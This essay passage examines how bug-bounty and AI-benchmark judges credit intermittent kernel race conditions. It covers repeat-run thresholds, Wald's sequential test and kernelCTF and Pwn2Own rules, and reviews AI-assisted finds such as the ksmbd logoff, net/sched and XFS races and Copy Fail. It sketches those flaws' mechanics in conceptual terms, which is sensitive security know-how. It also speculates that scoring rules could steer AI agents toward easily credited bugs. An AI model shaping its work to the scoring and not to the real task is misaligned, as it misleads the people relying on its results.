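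Even if an AI model doesn't respond to how bugs are credited, the people who operate it can. To search Apple's XNU kernel, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026, *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*) prompted agents with combinations of a kernel module and a class of bug, such as out-of-bounds access or use-after-free. An operator who wanted as many credited bugs as possible could leave race conditions off the list of bug classes. In the AI Cyber Challenge, four of the seven finalists gave their proof-writing agents guidance about particular classes of weakness. All seven submitted each distinct proof as soon as they could, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the scoring rules. The teams evidently designed their systems around the scoring, but this example concerns when they submitted bugs, not which bugs they looked for.

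### Fewer races found or fewer credited

Suppose an AI system takes no account of the crediting rule and finds 80 overflows and 20 races, each race crashing with probability *p* = 0.2 per run. A judge who demands five crashes in five runs will credit all the overflows and almost certainly none of the races, just as if the system had learned to avoid races. A count of credited bugs therefore cannot show whether the rule steers the search or only filters its results.

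If the system is still finding races, the judge can recover them by retesting old submissions under a more tolerant rule. If the system has stopped looking for them, the developer has to change its instructions or retrain it before it finds more.

Fuzzing tools can also reduce the share of races among reported bugs, even when the judge has no influence. A coverage-guided fuzzer concentrates on inputs that reach new code, but Bajaj and colleagues explain that a race may give it no sign of progress until the race occurs. They used an AI agent to direct a fuzzer towards related parts of the Linux kernel and found a race that ordinary fuzzing had missed. It had no stable reproducer at first, and Google paid $10,000 for it. A fall in the share of races after a judge adopted a strict rule would be stronger evidence of steering if the tools had stayed the same.

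The races in kernelCTF are some evidence against a strong version of the argument. Researchers had to demonstrate an exploit, not just a crash, but races still made up almost a quarter of the bugs. Requiring proof by execution evidently does not stop skilled people from looking for races when the reward is large enough. It might have more effect on an AI system that earns the same credit for every bug and can move on to another program within minutes.

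None of these studies isolates how the crediting rule affects which bugs AI systems find, and no other published study appears to do so. The claim that strict rules steer AI toward easier bugs is therefore a prediction from the incentives. It is a reasonable one, supported by good evidence that races are harder for AI agents to prove.

### The missing experiment

To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would give the same agents the same programs and the same budget of time and money, and change only how a judge awards credit. One group of agents would need five crashes in five runs to earn credit, and another would need one crash in five. The researchers would tell each group its rule in advance so that the agents could respond to it.

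The programs should contain several known bugs, some intermittent and some not, so that agents can choose which kind to pursue. The researchers would measure each bug's reproduction rate beforehand with a reference proof and use bugs of similar severity. They would also need patched copies of the programs to exclude crashes with other causes. As a check, some programs should contain only bugs that fail every time. The strict rule should make little difference to what agents find in those programs, and a large difference would mean that something else was affecting the results.

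The most important measurement would be how agents spend their time. The researchers should record every suspected bug, including those the agent abandoned, along with how long it worked on each and whether it submitted a proof. If the strict rule steers agents, those working under it will spend less time on races from early on, or give up on them sooner. If the rule only filters submissions, both groups will investigate and submit similar bugs, and only the verdicts will differ.

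The researchers could then judge every submission under both rules. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, similarly rescored one run by the GLM-5.3 model. CyberGym had accepted the model's proofs on 85.3% of tasks because they crashed the old version of a program but not the fixed one. When Ding and Wu also required evidence that the proof triggered the intended bug, the rate fell to 78.8%. The submissions were the same, so the difference came entirely from the scoring. An experiment on crediting rules could measure filtering this way, then measure steering by comparing the two groups' submissions under one rule.

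If races made up 24% of the bugs that agents pursued under the tolerant rule and 12% under the strict one, the experiment would need roughly 160 bugs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if the bugs were not independent, as may happen when several come from the same program or agent.

Researchers could start with a smaller experiment, rerunning K-REPRO on its 100 bugs and telling some agents that one crash is enough and others that the judge will require five crashes in five tries. At about $4 per attempt, two full runs would cost around $800, or more if the strict rule led agents to work longer. This would show whether the rule leads agents to make their proofs more reliable and how many hours that takes, which is the least certain part of the effort model. It would not show whether agents avoid races, because K-REPRO assigns the bug. The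 experiment should also use newer models. The best result in the original CyberGym paper was 22%, far below GLM-5.3's 85.3%, so GPT-5.1's success rates may already be a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Instructions might have much less effect than training, so a full test would also require training two copies of one model. Both copies would practise on the same mixture of bugs, including races, but one would get a strict reward and the other a tolerant one. They would then search unfamiliar programs under identical instructions, and the researchers would compare what they found. This would take a lot of computing power. MiMo's training used about 25,000 attempts in each step, roughly 1,000 of them at cybersecurity tasks, and a judge would have to run the resulting proofs several times. An AI laboratory that already trains models on vulnerability tasks is best placed to run this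 test, because it has most of the programs, judges and computing power.

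## Race conditions found with AI in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have already helped people find serious race conditions. For three races in the Linux kernel, the finders have published enough to show what the model did, what evidence first persuaded anyone that the bug was real, and in some cases how often the failure occurred. An AI tool also found Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that makes a useful comparison because it works on every run.

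### A logoff race found by reading code

Security researcher Sean Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol, when OpenAI released its o3 model. He decided to test o3 on bugs he had already found by hand. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, says that the model had no tools, so it could read code but not run it.

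Heelan chose a bug that could make the server keep using a user's record after freeing it during a Kerberos login. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for use-after-free bugs, and urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. He made the same request 100 times. Eight runs found the bug, 66 found nothing, and 28 raised false alarms. These figures add up to 102, so they contain a small error. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in three of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

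Heelan then gave o3 the code for every SMB command, about 12,000 lines, and made another 100 runs. o3 found the Kerberos bug in only one of them. But in the output of the other runs, he came across a report of a bug he had not known about, in the code that handles logoffs. The bug became CVE-2025-37899.

The new bug closely resembles the session race between a request and a logout. SMB lets two network connections share one session. If a logoff arrives on one connection, the server frees the user's record without waiting for requests on the other, and a thread handling such a request may still be using the record. The logoff code also clears the record's address just after freeing the record. Depending on the timing, the other thread may use freed memory, which an attacker might exploit, or find no address and crash. A judge who insisted on one type of crash could reject the proof even on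 a run where the race occurred.

The evidence for the bug was an explanation in the message accompanying Heelan's patch, which entered the kernel's code on 25 April 2025. The message explains that another thread can be using the record and gives an example of how. It contains no crash report or program for reproducing a crash, and Heelan's longer account gives no reproduction rate. The patch deletes the four lines that freed the record and cleared its address.

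Heelan's work was to choose the code, describe the server and its likely attackers to the model, and read its reports. He puts the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. At ten minutes a report, the time he thinks he would need to explain the Kerberos bug to a colleague, fifty false alarms would take more than eight hours to refute. In a reply to a reader, he wrote that a model could produce 99% nonsense without doing harm if there were some way to verify its answers. A strict judge could do that, but it would have rejected the race along with the false alarms because o3 had supplied nothing to run.

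The model's reasoning was useful even for a bug that Heelan already understood. He had proposed to repair the Kerberos bug by clearing the record's address after freeing it. The logoff code already did that, and he realised from o3's report that another connection could still use the record in the short time between freeing it and clearing its address. Some of o3's earlier reports on the Kerberos bug had identified this problem, while others contained the same mistake he had made. A test that reran a proof against his repair might easily have missed so short a window.

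### One race in the packet scheduler, reported twice

The Linux packet scheduler, net/sched, decides when and in what order network packets leave the machine. Its table of actions specifies what to do with certain packets. CVE-2026-53264 occurs when one thread looks up an action while another deletes it and immediately frees its memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-53264* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates its severity 7.8 out of 10.

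Lee Jia Jie found the race during an internship at STAR Labs, a security firm in Singapore. It was his first work on the Linux kernel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, Lee says he used AI to discover the bug, to write a proof that triggered KASAN (the Linux kernel's counterpart to AddressSanitizer), and to make the race happen more often. He does not name the model.

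The KASAN proof required less than an attack would, because KASAN can report the bug as soon as a thread touches the freed action. An attack also requires other data to take over the freed memory within the same short window. Otherwise, the kernel detects that the action is gone and gives up harmlessly. Lee's first proof also relied on operations that only an administrator may perform. It showed that the bug was real, but he had to reach the same code another way before an ordinary user could exploit it.

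At first the race took more than 15 minutes to trigger. After Lee reworked the test with AI's help, it took about five seconds, which is at least 180 times faster. He found AI useful for trying out changes quickly but still "lacking in reasoning ability", and says his own judgement was crucial in the fine-tuning. His account doesn't include enough detail to divide the credit more precisely.

How a strict judge would treat such a proof depends on how long each run may last. Suppose the race occurs at random moments, on average once every 15 minutes before the improvement and once every five seconds after it. A judge who requires the failure on three runs out of three would accept the proof with these probabilities:

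| Time limit for each run | Average wait of 15 minutes | Average wait of 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.0001% | 65% |
| 1 minute | 0.03% | Almost 100% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | Almost 100% |

The bug is equally real in both columns.

Lee later ran his finished demonstration, which took full control of the machine, ten times in a row on a laptop, and it succeeded every time, in 9 to 111 seconds. Three runs took longer than a minute, probably because the processor had slowed down to avoid overheating. A judge with a one-minute limit would have recorded only seven successes and might have called the demonstration unreliable. Even ten successes in ten runs don't establish that it nearly always works, because a demonstration that works only 74% of the time would succeed in every run in about one in twenty sets of ten.

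Lee had prepared it for TyphoonPwn 2026, a hacking contest whose fairly generous retry rule gave each participant three attempts within 30 minutes. But he was eighth in the queue, and the organisers closed the category after three other people had won, so nobody there judged his demonstration.

By then the kernel developers had a report of the same race. On 26 May, two days before the contest, Kyle Zeng (2026), writing from an OpenAI address, posted a patch titled *[PATCH net] net/sched*. He described the mismatched locking in a few sentences and included no crash report. He did not mention AI in his messages. Infosecurity Magazine calls the finder "KyleBot, an AI system", but kylebot is the name in Zeng's email address. Jamal Hadi Salim, one of the maintainers, approved the patch the next day, and two other developers soon did the same.

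Jakub Kicinski, another maintainer, called the explanation "quite inadequate" and asked for the order of events that led to the failure. He and Salim also wanted a different repair, so Salim wrote one and asked Zeng to try it. Zeng ran his proof several times on the repaired kernel, with artificial delays added to widen the race window, and the failure did not occur.

This was a control run, but Zeng does not say how many runs he made or how often the proof failed on the unrepaired kernel with the same delays. It is therefore hard to know how much the clean runs prove. Google's syzbot service then found other problems in Salim's patch that the proof had not exposed, so Salim wrote a second version. Its description sets out the harmful order step by step, as Kicinski had asked, and Zeng tested the new version before the developers adopted it.

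### An XFS race that leaves no trace

In July 2026 the security company Qualys disclosed a race in XFS, the standard filesystem on Red Hat's Linux and several related systems. Qualys' *RefluXFS* (2026) describes how its researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for a bug similar to Dirty COW, a well-known Linux race from 2016. The first passes found nothing. The researchers then narrowed the search to race conditions, then to the kernel's memory and filesystem code, and finally to individual filesystems. After several rounds, the model found the race, now CVE-2026-64600, and wrote a program that used it to take control of a machine.

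XFS can let two files share the same blocks on disk until someone changes one of them. Before writing to a shared block, a thread must make a private copy, and it briefly releases a lock while preparing to do so. If another thread completes its own copy in that time, the first thread checks an out-of-date block number, wrongly treats the block as private, and writes into the original file. A user with read-only permission for a file can change it this way.

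Qualys calls the attack "highly reliable" and reports that the program usually succeeds in under ten seconds, after a few hundred to a few thousand rounds. Each round is unlikely to work, but the program keeps trying until one does. If each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, at least one of 5,000 rounds will work more than 99% of the time. The reproduction rate is therefore tiny if the judge counts each round as a run, and close to 1 if the judge lets the whole program finish.

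When the attack succeeds, the kernel does not crash, print a warning or write anything to its log. K-REPRO's judge, which looked for a crash in the logs, would have counted this as a failure, however reliably the attack worked. The judge needs a purpose-written check, such as whether an ordinary user has changed a protected file. Such a check is easy to get wrong, because the write goes directly to the disk while other programs may still read an old copy of the file from memory. A check that reads the file in the usual way could therefore miss the change.

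Whether the proof works also depends on the machine. Fedora Server and recent versions of Red Hat's Linux are vulnerable as installed, but Ubuntu and Debian normally use another filesystem, so the proof would never work on a standard Ubuntu machine. It can also fail on a vulnerable machine if an administrator has made a backup copy of the target file that shares its blocks, because the race is then impossible against that file. A judge who did not know about the backup could run the proof all day without success.

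Qualys' staff tested the program before they accepted the finding. In a separate post on the bug, Qualys says they reviewed the model's reasoning, reproduced the attack and checked every technical claim. They also corrected the advisory, which the model had drafted. The maintainers received the advisory and the program together on 7 July, and the fix was in the main kernel nine days later.

The company believes that "direction, not capability, was the constraint" on what models could find. It sells security expertise, so it has an interest in saying this, but the early passes that found nothing support its view. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the same model, that it autonomously developed attacks from subtle race conditions on Linux and other systems. In the XFS case, people chose both the type of bug and the part of the kernel.

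### Copy Fail, which works every time

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) also lets an ordinary user take over a Linux machine, but it involves no race. Im (2026) explains in *Copy Fail* that a decryption routine in the kernel uses four bytes beyond the end of its output as scratch space. Under certain conditions, those bytes belong to the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the user may only read. The routine overwrites them and does not restore them.

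The idea came from Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, who had studied how the kernel's encryption code handles data from files. He suspected that few people had looked for bugs there. His colleagues gave Xint Code, their AI bug-hunting tool, a short prompt that named the code to examine and included his main observation. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious bug it found.

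Im's team ran one unmodified script successfully on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE. The tool's makers describe the script as "100% reliable" on Xint Code's *Copy Fail* website, but do not say how many runs that figure is based on. The claim has good outside support. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes the flaw as deterministic, and VulnCheck, which tracks exploits, counts more than 140 valid exploits for it, most of them derived from the original.

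Copy Fail would pass the repetition part of any strict test, but a judge who recognises only crashes might still reject it. The stray write goes to memory that is in legitimate use, so a sanitizer would probably not flag it. Unlike the XFS race, Copy Fail alters the copy of the file in memory and leaves the file on disk unchanged, so a judge who compared only the files on disk would catch the XFS attack and miss Copy Fail. Strict judges can therefore reject some bugs that are repeatable, and extra runs would not change the result.

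Copy Fail reproduces every time, but that did not make it easy to find. It had been exploitable since 2017, the year the XFS race entered the kernel. Gray expected testing and long use to expose bugs that fail every time, but ordinary use never combined the features that cause this one.

### What a strict judge would have had

Suppose a strict automatic judge runs each proof several times on an unmodified kernel, with KASAN switched on, and requires a crash or a KASAN report every time. It would have had very different material to work with in each case:

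| Finding | Evidence at the time | How often it failed | Strict judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMB logoff race | Reasoning about the code | No rate published | Reject: nothing to run |
| Packet scheduler race, Zeng's report | Reasoning, then clean runs of a repaired kernel with a widened race window | No rate published | Reject: no proof at first, and the later test altered the kernel |
| Packet scheduler race, Lee's early proof | KASAN report | More than 15 minutes to hit | Probably reject, unless runs can be very long |
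| Packet scheduler race, Lee's final version | Working demonstration | 10 of 10 runs, in up to 111 seconds | Probably accept, given a few minutes per run |
| XFS race | Working demonstration | Usually within 10 seconds | Reject: no crash or report |
| Copy Fail | Working demonstration | Every run, according to its finders | Probably reject: no crash or report |

The verdict on Lee's final version assumes that KASAN does not upset its timing, which he had tuned on an ordinary kernel.

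For the SMB race and Zeng's report, reasoning was enough to start the repair process. The readers in both cases were maintainers who knew the code, and Kicinski's objection shows that they did not accept just any explanation. An automatic judge works without such a reader, and the order of events that Kicinski asked for would be more useful to it than a general description, because software can at least check that each step exists in the code and that no lock prevents that order.

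Lee's work also supports part of the case for strict rules. To meet a contest's time limit, he cut the time his proof took from 15 minutes to seconds. But the first prize was $70,000, a much stronger reason to finish a proof than a single point.

### Searches that nobody wrote up

These cases show that AI can find intermittent bugs. They are much weaker evidence about whether it finds as many as it should, because people rarely publish failed searches. The published record might look the same if a thousand similar searches had produced only three good races. K-REPRO's agents proved fewer than a third of the races they attempted, even with the patch to guide them.

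Experts also chose the targets, and they often started from a bug they knew. Heelan asked for use-after-free bugs in code where he had already found one, and o3 found another involving the same record. Qualys asked for something like Dirty COW. Lee later found another kernel bug by searching for the mistake that had caused the packet scheduler race. According to VulnCheck, researchers commonly point their models at an AI-assisted discovery and find a series of very similar bugs. Several published races may therefore reflect a few human ideas. They are weak evidence of what a model would find if an operator gave it a large program and no hint that it should look for races.

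None of the three finders was working for a strict automatic judge, either. Heelan was doing his own research, Qualys was experimenting with a new model, and Lee was preparing for a contest that allowed retries. Their success is therefore not evidence for or against the idea that strict rules steer AI away from races.

Only Heelan says how many of his model runs failed. Qualys mentions only "initial passes" and "several iterations", and Lee does not say how many false leads the model gave him before it found the race. If Heelan had published only the logoff bug, readers would not have known that o3 missed the Kerberos bug in 99 of the same 100 runs.

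## Accepting a bug after repeated runs

To credit races like these, a judge has to decide how many crashes, in how many runs, are enough. Any threshold will reject some real bugs and accept some worthless submissions. The judge can calculate both error rates before anyone submits anything, using the reproduction rate *p* and the background failure rate *q*, which is the chance that a run fails for a reason other than the claimed bug.

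### One crash or two in twenty runs

Suppose the proof of a real race crashes the program on one run in five (*p* = 0.2), and a worthless submission crashes it by accident on one run in a hundred (*q* = 0.01). The judge runs every submission 20 times. If each run crashes with probability *x*, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives the chance of exactly *k* crashes in *n* runs:

C(*n*, *k*) × *x*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>

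Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* runs crash. For *k* = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The race has a 0.8<sup>20</sup> = 0.012 chance of never crashing, and the worthless submission has a 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 0.818 chance. A retry rule that accepts a bug after a single crash will credit the race 98.8% of the time, but also the worthless submission 18.2% of the time.

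Now suppose the judge requires two crashes. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>19</sup> = 0.058 for the race and 20 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>19</sup> = 0.165 for the worthless submission. Subtracting these leaves 93.1% and 1.7%. The same steps give the rest of the table:

| Crashes required in 20 runs | Real race accepted | Worthless submission accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 18.2% |
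| 2 | 93.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 58.9% | 0.004% |

Requiring two crashes instead of one makes the judge miss about six more real races in every hundred, but it eliminates nine in ten false acceptances. There seems to be little reason to accept a single unexplained crash when the judge has already done 20 runs.

These figures depend on both rates, though, and the judge usually knows neither. If accidents happen on 3% of runs rather than 1%, the two-crash rule accepts 12% of worthless submissions. If the race has *p* = 0.05, the same rule accepts it only 26% of the time. If a race is only as frequent as the accidents (*p* = *q*), counting crashes can't distinguish the two, however many runs the judge does.

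In that case, it helps to ignore any failure whose sanitizer report does not match the written claim, for example because it names a different type of error or an unrelated function. Suppose this lowers *q* from one run in a hundred to one in ten thousand. Accepting a submission after one matching crash in 20 runs then admits only 0.2% of worthless submissions, which makes the retry rule fairly reliable. The finder should list the acceptable reports in advance, because one race can crash a program in several ways, as the SMB logoff race does.

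### Wald's sequential test

The judge often needs fewer than twenty runs. If the first two both crash, there is little point in making the other eighteen. But a judge who keeps going until the result looks convincing will be convinced too often. A worthless submission with *q* = 0.01 has a 60% chance of crashing at least twice in 200 runs, and it is certain to crash twice eventually if the judge never stops.

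The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s how to check the evidence after every run without inflating the errors. The judge first sets the two rates to tell apart, here 0.2 for a real race and 0.01 for accidents, and the errors to tolerate. Suppose these are a 1% chance of accepting a worthless submission and a 10% chance of rejecting a real race. The test then goes as follows:

1. Start with an evidence ratio of 1. The ratio measures how much likelier the results so far are for a real race than for accidents.
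2. After a crash, multiply the ratio by 0.2 / 0.01 = 20.
3. After a clean run, multiply it by 0.8 / 0.99 = 0.808.
4. Accept the submission if the ratio reaches (1 − 0.10) / 0.01 = 90.
5. Reject it if the ratio falls to 0.10 / (1 − 0.01) = 0.101.
6. Otherwise, make another run.

A submission with two crashes in its first five runs might go like this:

| Run | Result | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|
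| 1 | Clean | 0.81 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.65 |
| 3 | Crash | 13.1 |
| 4 | Clean | 10.6 |
| 5 | Crash | 211, so accept |

If no run crashes, the ratio is 0.119 after ten runs and 0.096 after eleven, so the judge rejects the bug after eleven clean runs. If only one run crashes, the judge rejects the bug after 25 clean runs in total.

The limit of 90 keeps false acceptances down because every series of results that ends in acceptance is at least 90 times more likely with a real race than with accidents. Accidents therefore lead to acceptance at most one-ninetieth as often as real races do, or at most about 1% of the time. The true error rates are somewhat lower than the targets because the ratio usually passes a limit rather than landing exactly on it. Summing over all possible series gives a false-acceptance rate of about 0.5% and a false-rejection rate of 9.6%.

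The sequential test needs about 11 runs on average for the real race and 13 for the worthless submission. To meet the same targets with a fixed number of runs, the judge would need 25 runs and would accept the bug if at least three crashed. Stopping as soon as the verdict was certain would reduce the average to 14 runs for the race and 23 for the worthless submission. The sequential test therefore saves the most runs on bad submissions, where a judge with many submissions to check most needs the savings.

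Wald's test assumes that the runs are independent, which repeated runs on one machine may not be. Its verdict also depends on the two rates chosen. The test was set up to look for a race with *p* = 0.2 or more, so it will reject a real race with *p* = 0.05 about 83% of the time. Reaching a verdict on the rarer race will take about 19 runs on average, because the results fit neither rate well. Occasionally a submission can take many more runs, so the judge should set a maximum and say what happens when a submission reaches it.

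### The reliability marks in kernelCTF

Google's kernelCTF programme, which supplied the bugs for K-REPRO, has a published rule for proofs that work only some of the time. The rule applies to complete exploits, not to crashes alone. An entrant must take over one of Google's target machines and steal a "flag", a secret string that an ordinary user cannot read. The machine will not print the flag by accident, so *q* is practically zero and one success proves that the exploit works.

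The rules therefore use percentages to reward reliability. On the target that runs a recent long-term version of the kernel, Google pays a base reward of $21,337 and adds $10,000 if the exploit steals the flag on at least 90% of runs. An exploit below that mark can still earn the base reward. The bonus, nearly half the base reward, is for an exploit that other people can run and study without much trouble.

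Another target has experimental defences, one of which randomises where the kernel puts data. To be eligible there, an exploit must work on at least 70% of runs, probably because a random defence sometimes fails by luck. According to Calif's *A Race Within A Race*, the kernel keeps 16 pools of memory for each size of object and assigns requests to pools using a random seed chosen at start-up. An exploit that does nothing to bypass this defence, but needs two unrelated pieces of data to come from the same pool, would succeed about once in 16 start-ups. Under a retry rule with 20 attempts, it would have a 72% chance of being mistaken for a bypass, but its chance of succeeding on seven runs out of ten is less than one in a million.

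These figures may be out of date, because the rules that contain them list a randomised target built on kernel version 6.1.55, whereas Calif's exploit attacked one built on version 6.6. The rules also do not specify how many runs the automatic check makes.

A tight time limit can make an exploit less reliable. In March 2026, the entrant quanggle97 wrote publicly to the organisers, in *Add kernelCTF CVE-2025-38617_mitigation_cos*, that the check stops any run that has not produced a flag within 60 seconds. The exploit has to win a race twice, and its author estimated that it could succeed on 90 to 100% of runs if it had longer than a minute. To meet the limit, the exploit leaves out a step that would have confirmed whether the timing was right.

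The same entrant believed that an exploit on Google's ordinary cloud kernel needs only 10% reliability, but the published rules do not include that figure. Another user had tried the exploit locally and complained that its reliability was well below the 100% stated in its notes. The author replied that the notes were "just for reference" and usually copied from an older file. A judge should not trust the finder's own reproduction rate, even when the finder has a working exploit.

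A team that submitted another kernel exploit that month found that it worked in only about 10% of runs on GitHub Actions, the hosted service that runs the check. The team reported a success rate of 20 to 40% on its own machines and Google's live target (pjwhatforlunch, 2026, *Add kernelCTF CVE-2026-23274_cos*). At first the exploit had not worked on the hosted machines at all, and an organiser asked the team to fix that before Google would pay the first half of the reward. KASAN could not detect the bug, which involves uninitialised memory, so the organiser offered to review it by hand. The bug passed that review in April.

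The order of events in that case is worth copying. The team had already captured a flag and could then improve the exploit for the reliability check. For most kernelCTF targets, only the first entry on a given version gets paid, so an entrant who expects to be beaten will not delay submitting to make an exploit more reliable. If the first success secures the claim and the reliability check comes afterwards, the finder can submit quickly and still have time to improve the exploit.

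### What a "sane amount of re-runs" costs

The 90% mark has a loophole because Google's rules let an exploit qualify for the bonus "after a sane amount of re-runs if needed". Allowing re-runs is reasonable, since a hosted machine can run out of memory or lose its connection. But if an entrant can repeat a check merely because the exploit failed it, the effective mark is lower than 90%.

Assume, since the rules give no number, that each check makes ten runs and passes an exploit that succeeds on at least nine. An exploit with a true rate of 85% then passes a single check with probability

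0.85<sup>10</sup> + 10 × 0.15 × 0.85<sup>9</sup> = 0.197 + 0.347 = 0.54.

The chance that it fails three checks in a row is 0.46<sup>3</sup>, or a little under 0.10, so it passes at least one of three with probability 0.91. The effect on other exploits is just as large:

| True success rate | Passes one check | Passes at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 13% |
| 70% | 15% | 38% |
| 80% | 38% | 76% |
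| 85% | 54% | 91% |
| 90% | 74% | 98% |
| 95% | 91% | Over 99% |

Re-runs also help exploits that deserve the bonus. An exploit with a true success rate of 90% fails a single ten-run check about a quarter of the time, which seems harsh when $10,000 depends on it. The check is too short, and the judge can fix that without letting the entrant pick the best of several. If the judge combines all three checks and requires at least 27 successes in 30 runs, the 85% exploit passes 32% of the time and the 90% exploit 65%. If each check has 100 runs instead, the 85% exploit passes a single check only 10% of the time and at least one of three 27% of the time.

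A fair allowance would distinguish exploit failures from machine faults. The judge can discard and replace a run spoiled by a machine fault, provided the log shows what went wrong, and count every other run. Somebody should list the valid reasons for replacing a run before testing begins, because it is easy to blame the machine when an exploit has narrowly failed.

Selective repetition also affects published results about AI systems. Pu and colleagues report 64% for K-REPRO's repeated runs. This figure counts every bug reproduced at least once, so further attempts could raise it but never lower it. It fairly measures how many bugs the system can reproduce given several tries, but it is not comparable with another system's score from a single try.

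### Three attempts at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, avoids the problem of optional re-runs by fixing the number of attempts in advance. Under its October 2026 rules, each contestant gets up to three attempts of ten minutes each, all within half an hour, and needs only one success. Accepting a single success is safe because the contestant must run code of their choice on the target or retrieve secret data from it, and neither happens by accident.

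An exploit that works half the time has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A program can also try to trigger a race many times within the ten-minute limit for each attempt. A race that occurs once every 15 minutes on average, as in Lee's first proof, would appear in a single ten-minute attempt 49% of the time and in at least one of three attempts 86% of the time.

Contestants may change the exploit between attempts, and may give up one of their time slots to do so. If they do, the three attempts are no longer repetitions of one experiment, so they provide little evidence about any fixed *p*. This hardly matters for the contest, because contestants only have to show that they can break into the device. The sponsor can also extend a contestant's time at its discretion, for instance after a connection problem.

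Even with three attempts, good researchers can run out of time. At the Berlin contest in May 2026, which had the same limits, Giuseppe Calì could not get his exploit for the VMware ESXi hypervisor to work in the time allowed. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Stephen Fewer of the security company Rapid7 failed against Microsoft's SharePoint, and that a contestant from the DEVCORE team broke into it the next day. The contest recorded Calì and Fewer as unsuccessful because neither demonstrated a working exploit on the day, but their bugs may still have been real.

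The scoring gives contestants an odd incentive to attempt unreliable exploits rather than withdraw. Anyone who withdraws after the contest starts loses half the points the entry would have earned, while the rules list no such penalty for trying and failing. SharePoint was worth 10 points in Berlin, so withdrawing would have meant losing 5. A contestant who has registered an exploit that works one time in twenty is therefore better off attempting it. The cash prizes also favor an attempt, though less strongly for contestants who go later, because the Zero Day Initiative draws the order at random and pays the full prize only for the first success. Every later success still earns full points.

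### Paying for a higher reproduction rate

A retry rule gives finders little reason to improve a proof that already passes. A judge who wants more reliable proofs has to reward them, either with credit that rises with *p* or with a bonus for reaching a set threshold.

The effort model for races gives some idea of how each would work. In that model, two hours of work halve the chance that a run fails to show the bug, and the finder could earn 0.1 credits an hour by looking for overflows instead. Suppose the finder has already proved a race with *p* = 0.2, and the judge pays *p* credits for it, so that a perfect proof earns one credit. Further work then brings in:

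| Hour of extra work | Change in *p* | Credit gained |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 to 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Second | 0.43 to 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.60 to 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Fourth | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.08 |

The finder should work for three hours and stop at about 72%, because the fourth hour pays less than a search for overflows.

A bonus at 90%, by contrast, goes mainly to finders who were already close to it. Suppose the judge awards one credit for the proven race and, in the same proportion as kernelCTF, another 0.47 for a proof that works on 90% of runs. The finder at *p* = 0.2 needs six hours to get there, which earns 0.08 credits an hour, so this finder will not try and the maintainer gets no improvement. A finder who starts at 70% needs only a little over three hours, which earns 0.15 credits an hour, and will do the work. The judge may still want this bonus if a proof at 90% is useful and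 one at 72% is not.

Small measurement errors affect credit proportional to *p* less than credit based on a pass mark. If an exploit with a true success rate of 85% is given three ten-run checks, the best check will show a rate of about 94% on average. Picking that check raises a proportional payment by about a tenth, but raises the expected bonus under a pass mark by two thirds. Disputes should also be milder under proportional credit, because one unlucky run costs the finder a tenth of the payment rather than all of it.

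But proportional credit brings back the bias against races that repeated runs were supposed to remove, because it gives a race with *p* = 0.2 one fifth as much credit as an equally damaging overflow that reproduces every time. It would be better to give full credit, set by severity, once the judge has accepted the bug, and to make any credit for reliability separate and smaller. The reliability credit could well rise with *p*.

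Exploits can often be made much more reliable. When Zeng and colleagues combined their own stabilising technique with existing ones, the success rates of the kernel exploits they studied rose by 136% on average. A finder who has spent days with a bug can probably do this work more easily than a maintainer who has just heard of it. A programme could also pay separately for finding a bug, proving it and making the proof more reliable, which are separate stages in STAR Labs' account of the packet scheduler race.

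Rajat Gupta (2026), a security engineer at Qualcomm, proposes grading reports by the kind of evidence they contain in *Patching at AI Pace*, his slides for a conference of Linux networking developers. He complains that most reports now reaching the kernel's security inbox are raw model output without a reproducer. He sets out four gates: whether the bug can be triggered, whether the report explains its cause, whether the patch fixes it, and whether the patch breaks anything else. Reports that pass more gates get higher priority. An intermittent race could do well under this scheme, since a clear explanation and a sound patch would make up for a modest reproduction rate.

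Google's Chrome browser programme, by contrast, has cut back on paying for stronger proof. It used to pay bonuses to finders who showed that a bug gave control of the process that displays web pages, or unrestricted access to that process's memory. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that Google meant these bonuses to encourage submissions and confirm that bugs were exploitable, but ended them in May. Kovacs's *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (2026) reports that in October Google raised some rewards again and quadrupled the base rates for memory-safety bugs. A company with Google's testing equipment may no longer need finders to confirm much, but a small project still does.

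### Machine time and who pays for it

The cost of repeated runs matters mainly for rare bugs and slow targets. The table shows how many runs a judge needs for a 90% chance of seeing three crashes, which is enough to exclude accidents as long as they are at least twenty times rarer than the bug:

| Reproduction rate | Runs needed | Time at one second per run | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|---|
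| 0.2 | 25 | 25 seconds | 25 minutes |
| 0.01 | About 530 | 9 minutes | 9 hours |
| 0.0004 | About 13,300 | 3.7 hours | 9 days |

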